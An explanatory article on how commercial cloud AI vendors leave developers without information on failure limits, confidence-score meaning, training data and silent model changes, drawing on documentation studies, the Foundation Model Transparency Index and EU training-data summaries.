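# Opacity and missing documentation in commercial cloud AI services

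## How a cloud AI service works and what its user cannot see

A cloud AI service is a trained model that a company runs on its own machines and sells access to over the internet. Some recognise objects in photographs or transcribe speech. Others, built on large language models, write text and code. The company that trains or sells the service is its vendor, and the programmer or firm that builds an application on it is the developer. The developer's program sends a request to a web address, called an endpoint, and receives an answer. The rules for writing requests and reading answers are the service's application programming interface, or API.

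A cloud AI service spares the developer the work of collecting data and training a model. But the developer has little information for judging the service's answers, because the vendor keeps the model, the data and most of the test results private. The developer has to predict how the service will handle new photographs or questions, which requires knowing when it fails, what data went into it and when it changes. Vendors' documentation often omits this information.

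### From a photograph to a list of labels

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) reference page *DetectLabels* describes a whole exchange with Rekognition, the company's image-recognition service. The developer's program sends a JPEG or PNG image, either as raw data or as a pointer to a file in Amazon's storage. It can also set a maximum number of labels and a minimum confidence score. A confidence score is the number a service attaches to an answer, on a scale from 0 to 100 in Rekognition and from 0 to 1 at most other vendors. In AWS's example, a picture of a lighthouse on a rocky shore returns "lighthouse" at 98.46, "rock" at 79.21 and "sea" at 75.06. Each label comes with its broader categories, such as "vehicle" and "transportation" for "car".

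The scores come from a model that Amazon fitted to example images, which the response does not describe. Rekognition also omits every label that scores below 55 unless the developer sets another limit, and Google's image service, Cloud Vision, returns ten results unless the developer asks for a different number. If "dog" is missing from an answer, the model may have given it a low score, or ten other labels may have scored higher.

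A third possibility is that the service has no such label. AWS refers developers to a full list of its labels. *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2020) quotes a programmer who asked on the forum Stack Overflow whether Google had published a list for its service. A service can also change its labels after a developer has built an application that uses them. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the service stopped returning "man" and "woman" in February 2020 and began returning "person" for both. An application that searched its albums for the label "woman" would not have found any photograph it processed after that change.

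The score itself is hard to interpret. Google Cloud's reference page for *AnnotateImageResponse* defines it only as "Overall score of the result", with a range from 0 to 1. Another forum user quoted by Cummaudo and colleagues found it "not so clear to me what 'score' actually means". A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right, though that is the natural reading. Statisticians call scores calibrated if, among all answers with score *s*, a fraction *s* is correct, and a model's scores may not have this property. AWS's own example of a tulip gives developers reason to be wary, since "flower", "plant" and "tulip" all come back at exactly 99.0562. A picture is at least as likely to show a plant as a tulip, and usually somewhat likelier, so the identical figures look more like one score copied to three labels than three probability estimates.

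Applications nonetheless act on these numbers, usually by accepting only answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones, and the best setting depends on how the model's scores are distributed. Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) warned developers that a new text-recognition model would change this distribution, and included graphs of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at different thresholds. Google described the new model as an improvement, but a threshold tuned on the old one would still have let through a different mix of right and wrong answers.

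### From a prompt to a text

A request to a language model is simpler to write. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the program names a model, `gpt-6-astra`, supplies a prompt asking for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn, and receives a sentence about a unicorn called Luna. To produce the answer, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different texts. The example response contains no confidence score. This hardly matters for a bedtime story, but an answer about the dose of a medicine would also lack one.

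The developer also sees only part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, allows OpenAI to add system messages to the developer's input. These instructions take priority over the developer's own, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know what they contain or that they exist. If a chatbot declines a question that the developer told it to answer, the cause may be the model's training, the developer's wording or an instruction the developer has never read.

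Users also cannot see all of a model's output. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers pay for these reasoning tokens but cannot read them, although they can ask for a summary. In the sample bill on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the text the developer receives.

### Why an ordinary function is easier to predict

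Programmers are used to a different sort of component, one whose behavior is fully specified. A substring function, for example, takes a piece of text and two positions and returns the characters between them. A few lines of specification define the result for every possible input, including positions beyond the end of the text. A developer who has read those lines can use the function without knowing who wrote it or what examples the author had in mind.

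In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) ask readers to imagine a substring function built by machine learning, which would return the right characters only with some probability. The three vision services they queried in 2018 and 2019 could not be relied on to agree on a label for the same photograph, or to return the same label ten weeks later. Rosa, the paper's imaginary developer of a photo-sharing application, assumes they will do both because of her experience with ordinary libraries.

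A programmer writing a substring function starts from a rule and writes code to satisfy it. The builders of an image model have no rule for which arrangements of pixels make a dog, so they train the model on examples instead. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels in a large set of examples as closely as possible on average. This gives some reason to expect good results on similar images, but it does not guarantee a correct result for any single image, and there is less reason to expect good results on images unlike the examples. Publishing the weights would not supply the missing rule, because they determine which label the model outputs, not whether the photograph actually contains a dog.

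Developers also have incomplete knowledge of ordinary software, which has bugs and poor manuals. But a bug is a departure from stated behaviour, so a developer can recognise it, report it and expect a repair. An image service that labels a collie as a sheep has not contradicted its documentation. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers think of their instructions as a function and users' messages as its arguments. This comparison helps in organising a prompt, but an instruction to a model only makes some outputs more likely and does not determine the result. The same guide tells developers to build tests that monitor what their prompts produce.

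Since no specification is available, users need other information in its place. Test results show how often the model was right and on what material. Failure limits are the conditions, such as poor light, an accent or a type of question, under which the service becomes unreliable. Training-data provenance describes where the training data came from and how the vendor collected and selected it. Researchers have proposed model cards for models and datasheets for datasets as standard documents for this information.

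### Three gaps

If a vendor doesn't state when its service is likely to fail, developers can't decide where to add checks. A developer who knows that accuracy falls in poor light can send dark photographs to a human reviewer and let the rest through. Otherwise, the developer must review every photograph, review none, or find the limit by experiment. Some services return only part of the information a developer needs. Rekognition, for example, will report an image's brightness, sharpness and contrast on request, each from 0 to 100, but to use a brightness score of 20, a developer must also know how often the labels are wrong at that brightness.

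**Unknown training data** makes it harder for a developer to anticipate a model's weak spots. Suppose a vendor trained a speech service almost entirely on American callers. A developer in Glasgow who knew this would test Scottish voices first. Knowing the training data narrows the search for weak spots, though it is only indirect evidence because a model may cope well with material that was rare in its training. Vendors can disclose as little as a date. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one fact about the model's training data, a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic gave two dates for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5: training data through July 2025, with knowledge at its most reliable only through January 2025. Such dates warn a developer against relying on the model for recent events but don't show how much Welsh or tax law the data contained.

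**Unannounced changes**, or silent changes, undermine the tests a developer has already run. When the vendor substitutes another model at the same endpoint, the old test results may not hold for the new model, and a developer who has not heard of the substitution has no reason to test again. The interface can stay the same even when the model changes. When Google replaced its labelling model in 2020, it assured developers that the interface would not change, so their programs would have kept running while the labels changed. The version of OpenAI's general web interface is still dated October 2020, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*, although the models behind it have changed many times since.

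The usual defence against updates that alter results is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model. OpenAI recommends it for applications in production and gives `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` as an example, but for GPT-6 Astra it lists only one name, without a date. Developers also cannot always tell from a name whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers permanently to one fixed version.

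Image services give developers less control over model versions. Rekognition reports the version of its labelling model with each answer, but developers cannot choose a version in the request. Google lets them request the "latest" or "legacy" model, but the model behind each name changes over time. When Google updated its labelling model in 2024, developers had 90 days to try the new version before it became the default, and another 90 days in which they could still use the old one. That was enough time to test again, but developers who preferred the old model could only postpone the change.

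Even a pinned version can behave differently over time. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but it warns that changes to the systems around the model, including the sampling software and the safety classifiers that screen for harmful material, occasionally cause minor differences. Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice of July 20, 2026 that a group of older audio and transcription models would shut down on January 20, 2027.

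A developer who suspects a silent change may be unable to confirm it. In *Model changes*, a thread on a Google developer forum, one user reported that Cloud Vision no longer found objects it had found around June 2021, and asked how Google told customers which objects the model supported. The reply was that the release notes showed no change to the default model. The model may not have changed, and the cause may have been a difference in the user's own images or settings, but the user could not inspect the model to find out.

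### A photo application in numbers

Suppose a photo application accepts 10,000 labels, each with a confidence score of 0.9. If the score matches real accuracy, about 1,000 of the labels are wrong, and the developer may decide that this error rate is acceptable. But if accuracy on night photographs is only 60%, about 4,000 of 10,000 night labels with the same score are wrong. The developer can't see this difference in the responses, because both sets show labels with a score of 0.9.

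This can happen without the vendor misreporting anything. Suppose 1,000 of the original 10,000 labels came from night photographs and 400 of those labels are wrong, as are 600 of the 9,000 daytime labels. With 1,000 errors in total, a score of 0.9 is right for the whole collection, but it is too low for the daytime pictures, where accuracy is about 93%, and far too high for the night ones, where it is 60%. Calibration is always relative to a population of inputs, and a developer whose users mostly photograph concerts and street life after dark has a different population from the vendor's.

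Raising the threshold to 0.95 might help, or it might discard correct and incorrect labels in equal proportion. The developer can measure the problem by checking a sample by hand. If the true accuracy on night photographs is 60%, a sample of 200 labels will give a figure within about 7 percentage points of that in 19 samples out of 20, far below 90%. This takes perhaps an afternoon, but only a developer who already suspects night photographs will do it. The same application will also receive photographs of fog, snow, old prints and screens. Each of these needs its own sample, and every sample needs checking again once the vendor replaces the model.

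## Studies that read and score vendors' documentation

The simplest way to find out what vendors leave out is to list questions, read the public documentation and note which questions have answers. Researchers can do this without access to the model, and anyone can check their scores against the documentation. The method shows what a vendor has written but not whether it is true, and a question may count as answered even if the answer does not help a developer decide anything.

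### A checklist from ordinary software

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements of API Documentation*, applied this method to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision. To build their checklist, they searched three databases of research papers in May 2019, screened 4,501 results and kept 21 studies of what makes API documentation good. From these they drew 34 kinds of content. Twelve cover how to use the API, such as quick-start guides and code samples; seven cover its purpose and limits; three cover the concepts behind it; six cover support, such as troubleshooting hints; and six cover layout and navigation.

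The researchers then surveyed 104 developers about the value of each kind of content. Twenty-two belonged to their own research group, 38 came through social media and forums, and 44 came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements alternated between praising and dismissing a kind of content, which made it easier to spot people who had not read them. The researchers gave each answer 0 to 4 points, with more points for answers that favoured the content, and divided the average by 4 to get a score. For example, two answers of "strongly agree" to statements praising the content and one neutral answer give an average of (4 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 3.33 points, or a score of 0.83.

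Developers wanted almost every item in the survey. None scored in the lower two of five bands, and only six scored in the middle one. Statements of what an API cannot do and definitions of technical terms both scored very highly. Theory that connects an API's parts to the concepts of its field was among those six, although Cummaudo and colleagues trace much of the confusion about vision services to a lack of understanding of how such systems work. Developers may undervalue an explanation they do not know they lack. Agreeing with a survey statement also requires no trade-off, so the scores are a poor guide to which omission a vendor should fix first.

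The result for limitations is less reliable than the others. Thirteen respondents completed only part of the questionnaire, and their average answer was more than one standard deviation from the mean only on the limitations item. The researchers considered the partial responses valid only if that item was excluded.

The lead author downloaded the three services' documentation between March 14 and 18, 2019 and marked each item as present, partly present or absent. The table lists the items most relevant to a developer's work.

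| Content | Google Cloud Vision | Amazon Rekognition | Azure Computer Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-start guide | Present | Partly: exercises, but little on the client libraries | Present |
| Tutorials | One feature at a time | Extensive, combining several features | Combining several features |
| Advice on good practice | Little specific to image recognition | The most detailed of the three | Only for classifiers that customers train themselves |
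| Release notes | Updated fairly often | Major releases only, none since 2017 | Updated fairly often |
| Limitations | Spread over reference pages | On a page of their own | Spread over reference pages |
| Pages on underlying concepts | None found | None found | Present |
| Troubleshooting hints | None found | For video only | None found |
| Licensing information | None found | None found | Partly present |
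| Diagrams of the API | None found | None found | None found |

To define its terms, Google linked to a general machine learning glossary that had few entries on images and that the researchers thought too technical for many application developers. Microsoft's plain-language introduction served them slightly better. Google also used the name "label detection" for the function Microsoft called "image tagging", so developers moving between the services had to work out that the two were equivalent.

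The entry for limitations looks more reassuring than it should. Amazon's page listed limits such as the permitted image sizes and file types, and the largest number of faces or words that Rekognition would detect in an image. These limits help developers send valid requests, but do not describe when the service is likely to fail. A developer could have followed every rule about image size and still not known how the service would perform on photographs taken at night.

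This weakness arises because the checklist was drawn from 21 studies of conventional programming interfaces. None of its 34 items covers accuracy, the meaning of a confidence score or training data, so a service could have earned full marks even if its vendor disclosed nothing about that data. The item closest to the problem of silent changes is release notes, and Cummaudo and colleagues examined what the notes contained as well as whether they existed. They found that even the more frequently updated notes left out changes in the labels that a service returned, and recommended that vendors list new labels and warn of side effects. They also suggested linking the word "score" in the reference pages to an explanation of probability.

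Overall, they judged that the vendors covered most of what developers expect of API documentation. One person did the scoring and no second reader checked it, so someone else might have marked a "partly" in the table as "present". But the broad finding shows that in 2019 these vendors knew how to write manuals and had put work into tutorials and code samples. Developers lacked information specific to trained models, which the conventions of software documentation had never required.

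### What vendors have added since

Vendors now publish some documents written specifically for AI services. AWS launched its AI Service Cards on November 30, 2022 (AWS, 2022). Each card brings together a service's intended uses, limitations, design choices and recommended practices, much like the model cards researchers had already proposed. The first three covered face matching in Rekognition, the reading of identity documents in Textract, and the transcription of recorded American English in Transcribe. Rekognition's labelling of objects and scenes did not get a card at the launch.

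The cards' narrow scope makes them harder to misread than a card for a whole speech service with one accuracy figure for all its languages. The developer in Glasgow can see from the title of the Transcribe card that it covers American English, and that any test results for Scottish voices will have to come from elsewhere.

Each card also applies to a particular release. AWS ties the face-matching card to the release that was current on October 30, 2024. The card for *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, which checks whether a real person is in front of the camera, applies to the release of November 27, 2023, and the card for *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* applies to the release of November 7, 2022. A developer can use these dates to match a card to a version of the service, which was not possible with the ordinary reference pages of 2019. But a developer who reads the Textract card four years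 after its release date cannot tell from the date alone whether AWS has left the service unchanged or has not revised the card.

Microsoft calls its equivalent documents Transparency Notes and says they are meant to explain how a system works, what it can and cannot do, and how to get the best performance from it. A related Microsoft page, *Characteristics and limitations for using Image Analysis*, defines accuracy as how well the output corresponds to what is visible in an image. Microsoft suggests that developers measure accuracy by comparing the output with their own ground truth (labels they know to be right). AWS likewise recommends on its cards that customers test a service on their own content for each intended use.

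This is good advice, since a vendor's accuracy figure may not carry over to a developer's own images, but it leaves the testing to developers. If a thousand developers each collect 200 foggy photographs to find out how a service handles fog, they repeat a test that the vendor could run once and publish. A published figure would not replace a developer's own test, but it would help the developer decide whether that test was worth the time.

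Some of the warnings are specific enough for developers to act on. The trade publication Biometric Update quotes the Transcribe card's warning that "inconsistently modifying audio inputs" could produce "unfair outcomes for different demographic groups". For example, if an application removes background noise only from recordings made on newer phones, the transcripts may be worse for people with older phones. The developer can prevent this because they control the processing.

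Microsoft acknowledges in its *Overview* of automatic image descriptions, in the Azure China edition of its documentation, that captions can contain embarrassing errors, such as labelling a man "woman" or an adult woman "girl". It says these errors occur "on rare occasions", which might mean one caption in 50 or one in 5,000. A developer building a family photo album could perhaps accept either rate, but one describing photographs of politicians for a newspaper could not.

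On the same page, Microsoft recommends accepting captions that score at least 0.4 in version 3.2 of the service, but notes that the right threshold depends on the images. This gives developers a usable starting point, whereas Google only defines an "overall score". The recommendation also suggests that the score is not the probability that a caption is right, since otherwise Microsoft would be advising developers to accept some captions that are more likely wrong than right.

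Microsoft directs developers to version 4.0 of Image Analysis, which can avoid some of the gender errors by writing gender-neutral captions. Microsoft also states in its Azure documentation for China that it will retire the Image Analysis API on September 25, 2028, after which requests will fail. This gives developers clear, early warning of the retirement but does not help them with smaller changes before then.

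*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a statement by Amazon that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova language models. Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, does assign every model a life-cycle stage, which can warn developers that a model is nearing retirement. A versioning protocol would also explain when Amazon changes a model under an existing name and how it tells customers.

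The following table sets examples from the four services side by side.

| Service | Document and date | Information on errors, limits or data | Versions and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | Service announcement, 2021; notice of a new labelling model, 2024 | Graphs of wrongly accepted and rejected answers by threshold, for a text-recognition model | 90 days to try the new labelling model, then 90 more in which the old one stayed available |
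| Amazon Rekognition face matching | Service Card for the release of October 30, 2024 | Recommendation to test on one's own content | AWS ties the card to one release and expects to revise it as the service changes |
| Azure Image Analysis | Undated pages | Warning of gender errors in captions; suggested threshold of 0.4 for version 3.2 | Microsoft recommends version 4.0; the API ends on September 25, 2028 |
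| Amazon Nova Premier | Amazon's report to the index, 2025 | Test results for capabilities; no size, language mix or subject mix for the training data | Wan and colleagues record a life-cycle stage for each model but no public versioning protocol |

A developer would struggle to rank the four because Google's graphs describe errors at different thresholds, Microsoft's warning describes a kind of error, and AWS's recommendation describes a test the developer should run. Researchers comparing vendors need to ask them all the same questions, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

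### One hundred questions for model vendors

A foundation model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Language models such as Nova and GPT are the best-known kind. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the vendors of these models on 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. A vendor earns one point for each sufficient disclosure, so scores can range from 0 to 100.

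In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover how the model was made, including its data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use after release. All indicators count equally, so a vendor gets as much credit for naming the company whose computers it used as for listing the sources of its licensed data, although the list would be far more useful to a developer.

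Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports on the indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, a firm that sells language models to businesses. The researchers compiled reports from public material for six more: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They did not score the other ten, which included Microsoft. Two researchers then independently scored each of the 13 companies on all 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the remaining 138 by discussion.

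Finally, the vendors saw their scores and could supply corrections or further disclosures. This step raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21's by 19, so a score depends partly on how much effort a vendor puts into responding to the researchers. Small differences between scores mean little, because there were about ten initial disagreements per vendor. Google's 41 points and Amazon's 39 are practically the same result.

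The project also produced some evidence of how easily readers overlook disclosures. For the six vendors that did not write reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per vendor, while the team found more than the agent on eight. If specialists with a checklist miss this much, a developer with a deadline will miss more. Studies without a second search of this kind may also have marked information "absent" that vendors had disclosed. Almost all of the agent's extra finds concerned the model and its use. It added at most one indicator per vendor on how the model was made, so poor searching is unlikely to explain the low scores for training data.

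The scores were low, with the 13 vendors averaging 41 points in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 with 66. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The eight vendors that keep their models' weights private averaged about 35, compared with 50 for the five that publish them. The lower average is more relevant to developers who can reach a model only through its vendor's API.

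Vendors disclosed least about the properties of their training data. They earned 15% of the available points on the five indicators for the data's size, languages, subject areas, accessibility to outsiders and replicability, and eight of the 13 vendors earned none. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power, 29% on the model's impact and 31% on how they had acquired their training data, but 69% on rules of acceptable use.

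Some of the indicators correspond closely to a developer's needs. The table shows how many vendors satisfied them.

| Disclosure | Vendors out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 |
| A protocol for versions and retirement | At most 7 |
| The size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
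| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| The sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| The overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The finding in the last row weakens the one in the second. Train-test overlap is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, and it inflates test scores because the model may reproduce an answer it has already seen. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 were in the training data. A model that gets all 200 right, and 60% of the other 800, scores 68%. A developer whose users ask new questions should expect 60%. The developer cannot correct the score without knowing the overlap. Wan and colleagues found that no vendor adequately measured and disclosed this overlap, although 12 published test results.

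The first and third rows together show that all vendors kept a change log, but several, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, disclosed no versioning protocol. Developers who use these vendors' models may learn that a model has changed without knowing whether the old version will stay available, or for how long. The log may also be incomplete, because it contains only the changes the vendor chose to enter. Detecting others requires querying the service repeatedly.

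The index has become less precise about whether vendors disclose their models' limitations. Earlier editions had a separate group of indicators for limitations, but in 2025 the researchers merged it with trustworthiness and risks under the single name "risks". As an example of what can count as a good answer in this group, IBM reports scores for its Granite model between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better, on seven kinds of harm, such as deception and leaking personal information. This is more than most vendors publish, but it would not tell a developer whether the model misreads insurance contracts.

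The 2025 rules also let a vendor earn a point without supplying the information if it says that another company holds it and names that company. The researchers introduced this rule because a vendor that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. IBM and Writer made similar statements about the use of their models, saying they lack details from the businesses that deploy them. Writer still received full marks for usage data and IBM received 80%, although no vendor in the index published detailed statistics on the amount of usage. An honest admission of this kind helps readers know whom to ask next, but a high score in this category does not mean that the figures are available.

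A point also doesn't show that a statement is correct. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Wan and colleagues remark that outsiders can hardly estimate such costs. That means outsiders can hardly check them either. Such figures may well be accurate, but the evidence for them is that the company published them in a public report under its own name, and a false statement there could embarrass it later.

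### How far disclosure fell in 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. The researchers collected public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second, the vendors wrote reports in which each made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from the change in how information was collected. A developer who read only a vendor's ordinary documentation might never have seen this new information.

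The 17-point drop is harder to interpret because the vendors, the questions and the way answers were collected all changed at once. DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) first entered the index in 2025. The average for the nine vendors included in both years fell by 6 points, from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025.

All nine had written their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Vendors that wrote reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others 25. Vendors can put unpublished information into a report, but those willing to write one may also be more open to begin with. To separate these two effects, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on things any outsider can find, such as published weights or terms of use. Vendors that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others 3.5. They were somewhat more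 open, but the difference is proportionally much smaller than in the total scores, so the reports themselves probably account for a good part of the gap.

Seven vendors wrote their own reports in both years, and their average score fell from 56 to 54. The average changed little because large gains and losses offset each other. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, AI21 9, Google 6 and Amazon 2. Mistral, which stopped writing reports, lost 37. The decline was not uniform, but the small change in the average is not reassuring, because many more people use the models of OpenAI, Google and Meta than those of IBM and Writer.

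Even these comparisons mix old and new questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 are revised, split or merged versions of earlier ones and 55 are new. Many became stricter. In 2024 a vendor could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities for which it had specifically optimised the model in the later stages of training, so a vendor whose documents were equally informative in both years could have lost the point. Other changes helped vendors, such as a requirement to disclose only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, which would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers.

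The best evidence of a real decline therefore comes from individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used but no longer the number, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. Amazon had promised users of its earlier Titan models notice of each new version and time to migrate, but it said it had no public protocol for Nova.

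Amazon's change would affect developers most directly. Part of Mistral's decline reflects a different product, because it submitted an open-weight model for scoring in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. The examples show that several large vendors did disclose less, but the 17-point figure does not measure how much less.

Vendors also became less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. If this decline continues, the researchers will rely more on what they can find themselves, and that alone may lower scores further.

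### Other checklists and other averages

The December 2025 edition is still the latest, but other researchers have started to reuse its indicators. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of them to successive releases of language models, counting only disclosures about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. ChatGPT proposed the scores and the two authors verified them. Keeping the indicators fixed across releases avoids the main difficulty in comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index.

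*Silent Updates* (2026) provides a scorecard for changes after release, based on public documentation, terms of service and ordinary use of the vendors' APIs, and links each score to its evidence. A low score means that outsiders cannot find a verifiable disclosure, and the paper does not treat it as a sign of misconduct. A vendor may test every update thoroughly and publish none of the results. But a developer deciding whether to test again cannot tell that vendor from a careless one.

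A different checklist can make the industry look much more open. *MÖVE* (2026), an evaluation of language models for the German public sector, scores 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions derived from the EU's AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, came first with 90%. The lowest-scoring model got 43%, slightly above the average in the 2025 transparency index.

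The choice of models explains some of this difference. The ten highest-scoring models in *MÖVE* all have publicly available weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which scored 74%. In the transparency index, OpenAI received 35 points for o3, a model it offers only through its own services and API. The two studies also use different questions, so these scores don't measure how much more OpenAI discloses about GPT-OSS than about o3. Someone choosing between services will learn more from the answers to a few relevant questions, such as whether the vendor lists its data sources or commits to keeping old versions available, than from either total.

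## Why vendors leave out limits and data sources

A vendor may omit information because it cannot supply it or because it would rather not. The difference affects the remedy, since a law can make a reluctant vendor disclose what it knows but cannot recover records that nobody kept. Vendors' explanations are not enough to show which reason applies, because a vendor has reason to seem unable rather than unwilling. What vendors publish is better evidence. If disclosure is difficult, large vendors can be expected to publish more than small ones, and all vendors can be expected to publish at least the facts that are easy to state. If vendors are protecting an interest, they will omit even easy facts when disclosure could harm that interest.

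### Could vendors list their data sources?

Language models learn from text collected across much of the public web, and nobody catalogued it as it was collected. In Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes a bill that would make vendors list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. He thinks such a list is practically impossible to make. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and a software company can register code without showing it to the public. A vendor with a billion web pages therefore cannot simply look up which of them contain registered works.

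Mullin's argument is convincing about the legal status of each work, but much less so about where the work came from. A crawler, which downloads web pages, has to request each page from a named site. The EU AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models) to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the top 10% of the domains a vendor has scraped, with a shorter list for small companies.

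OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists kinds of sites, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", but doesn't name any. It also describes how OpenAI's crawler respects sites' opt-outs and how OpenAI filters out domains known for persistent copyright infringement. This requires handling domain names, so OpenAI should be able to list the largest ones.

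OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, had found 39 of these summaries by August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no vendor named the sites it crawled. Most vendors named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated versions they had used, although this would have taken only one line.

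Larger vendors do not disclose more. *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL's graded list of the summaries, gave small vendors of open models such as Pleias and OpenLLM France an A or A+ for transparency, and gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a C+ or C. The comparison is a little unfair, because a small vendor that trains on a few published datasets has less to describe. But if small vendors can afford the paperwork, the largest companies surely can too.

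The European Commission allows vendors to omit information about models released in the EU before August 2, 2025, if it is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they state and justify the gaps. This exception doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months after that date, when OpenAI had known for some time which records it would need.

### Trade secrets

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI named two broad sources of training data, publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. It withheld all details of how it had built the dataset, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. xAI makes the commercial argument more strongly in its lawsuit against California's training-data law, where it calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues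 California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

The law firm Goodwin explains in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that vendors spend heavily on experiments to decide which data to use and how to clean it, and a competitor who saw the results could skip some of that work. Because of this concern, the European Commission asked for less detail about some types of source than others.

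Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future doubt that the summaries would reveal much. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), they argue that all the major vendors train their core models on essentially the same publicly available material, so complete lists of the top domains would be nearly identical and contain no meaningful trade secrets. But the lists would make this shared dependence on public sources hard to ignore, and Warso and Keller suspect that vendors are reluctant to admit it.

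Nobody outside the companies can check this claim without the missing lists. In a comparison of 11 EU summaries published on a personal website, Kieran Maynard found meaningful differences in the sources that vendors reported. But vendors describe their sources by category, so two vendors could differ in their use of customers' data, for example, and still have crawled the same sites.

Even if Warso and Keller are right about the sources, a vendor may have good reason to hide how it uses them. Suppose two vendors start from the same web archive. One discards 90% of it and trains its model on the scientific papers four times, while the other keeps half and trains on each document once. Their lists of domains could match even though their models differ greatly. Trade secrecy is therefore a reasonable ground for withholding filters and proportions, but a poor one for withholding the names of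 public websites. The case for secrecy is also stronger for data that a vendor buys or commissions. OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work, and a rival who knew the details could commission similar ones.

Warso and Keller also suggest that vendors were deliberately delaying. The duty to publish summaries for new models began in August 2025, but enforcement did not start until August 2026, so each vendor could wait for another to go first. The vendors' behavior fits this explanation. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. All three have since published them. However, waiting cannot explain why OpenAI still named no domains a month after enforcement began.

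### Copyright claims

Copyright gives vendors a more direct reason to withhold the names of sites. Wan and colleagues think lawsuits against AI companies discourage them from disclosing training data, and they mention one, brought by authors over pirated books, that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In *Weekly take*, a column for intellectual-property lawyers, Rebecca Newman cautions that the settlement "isn't that relevant to AI training".

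If a vendor's liability depends on where it got its copies of copyrighted works, a list of sources that names a pirate library gives claimants evidence against the vendor. Claimants have to find out the sources through the courts when the vendor writes only "publicly available data".

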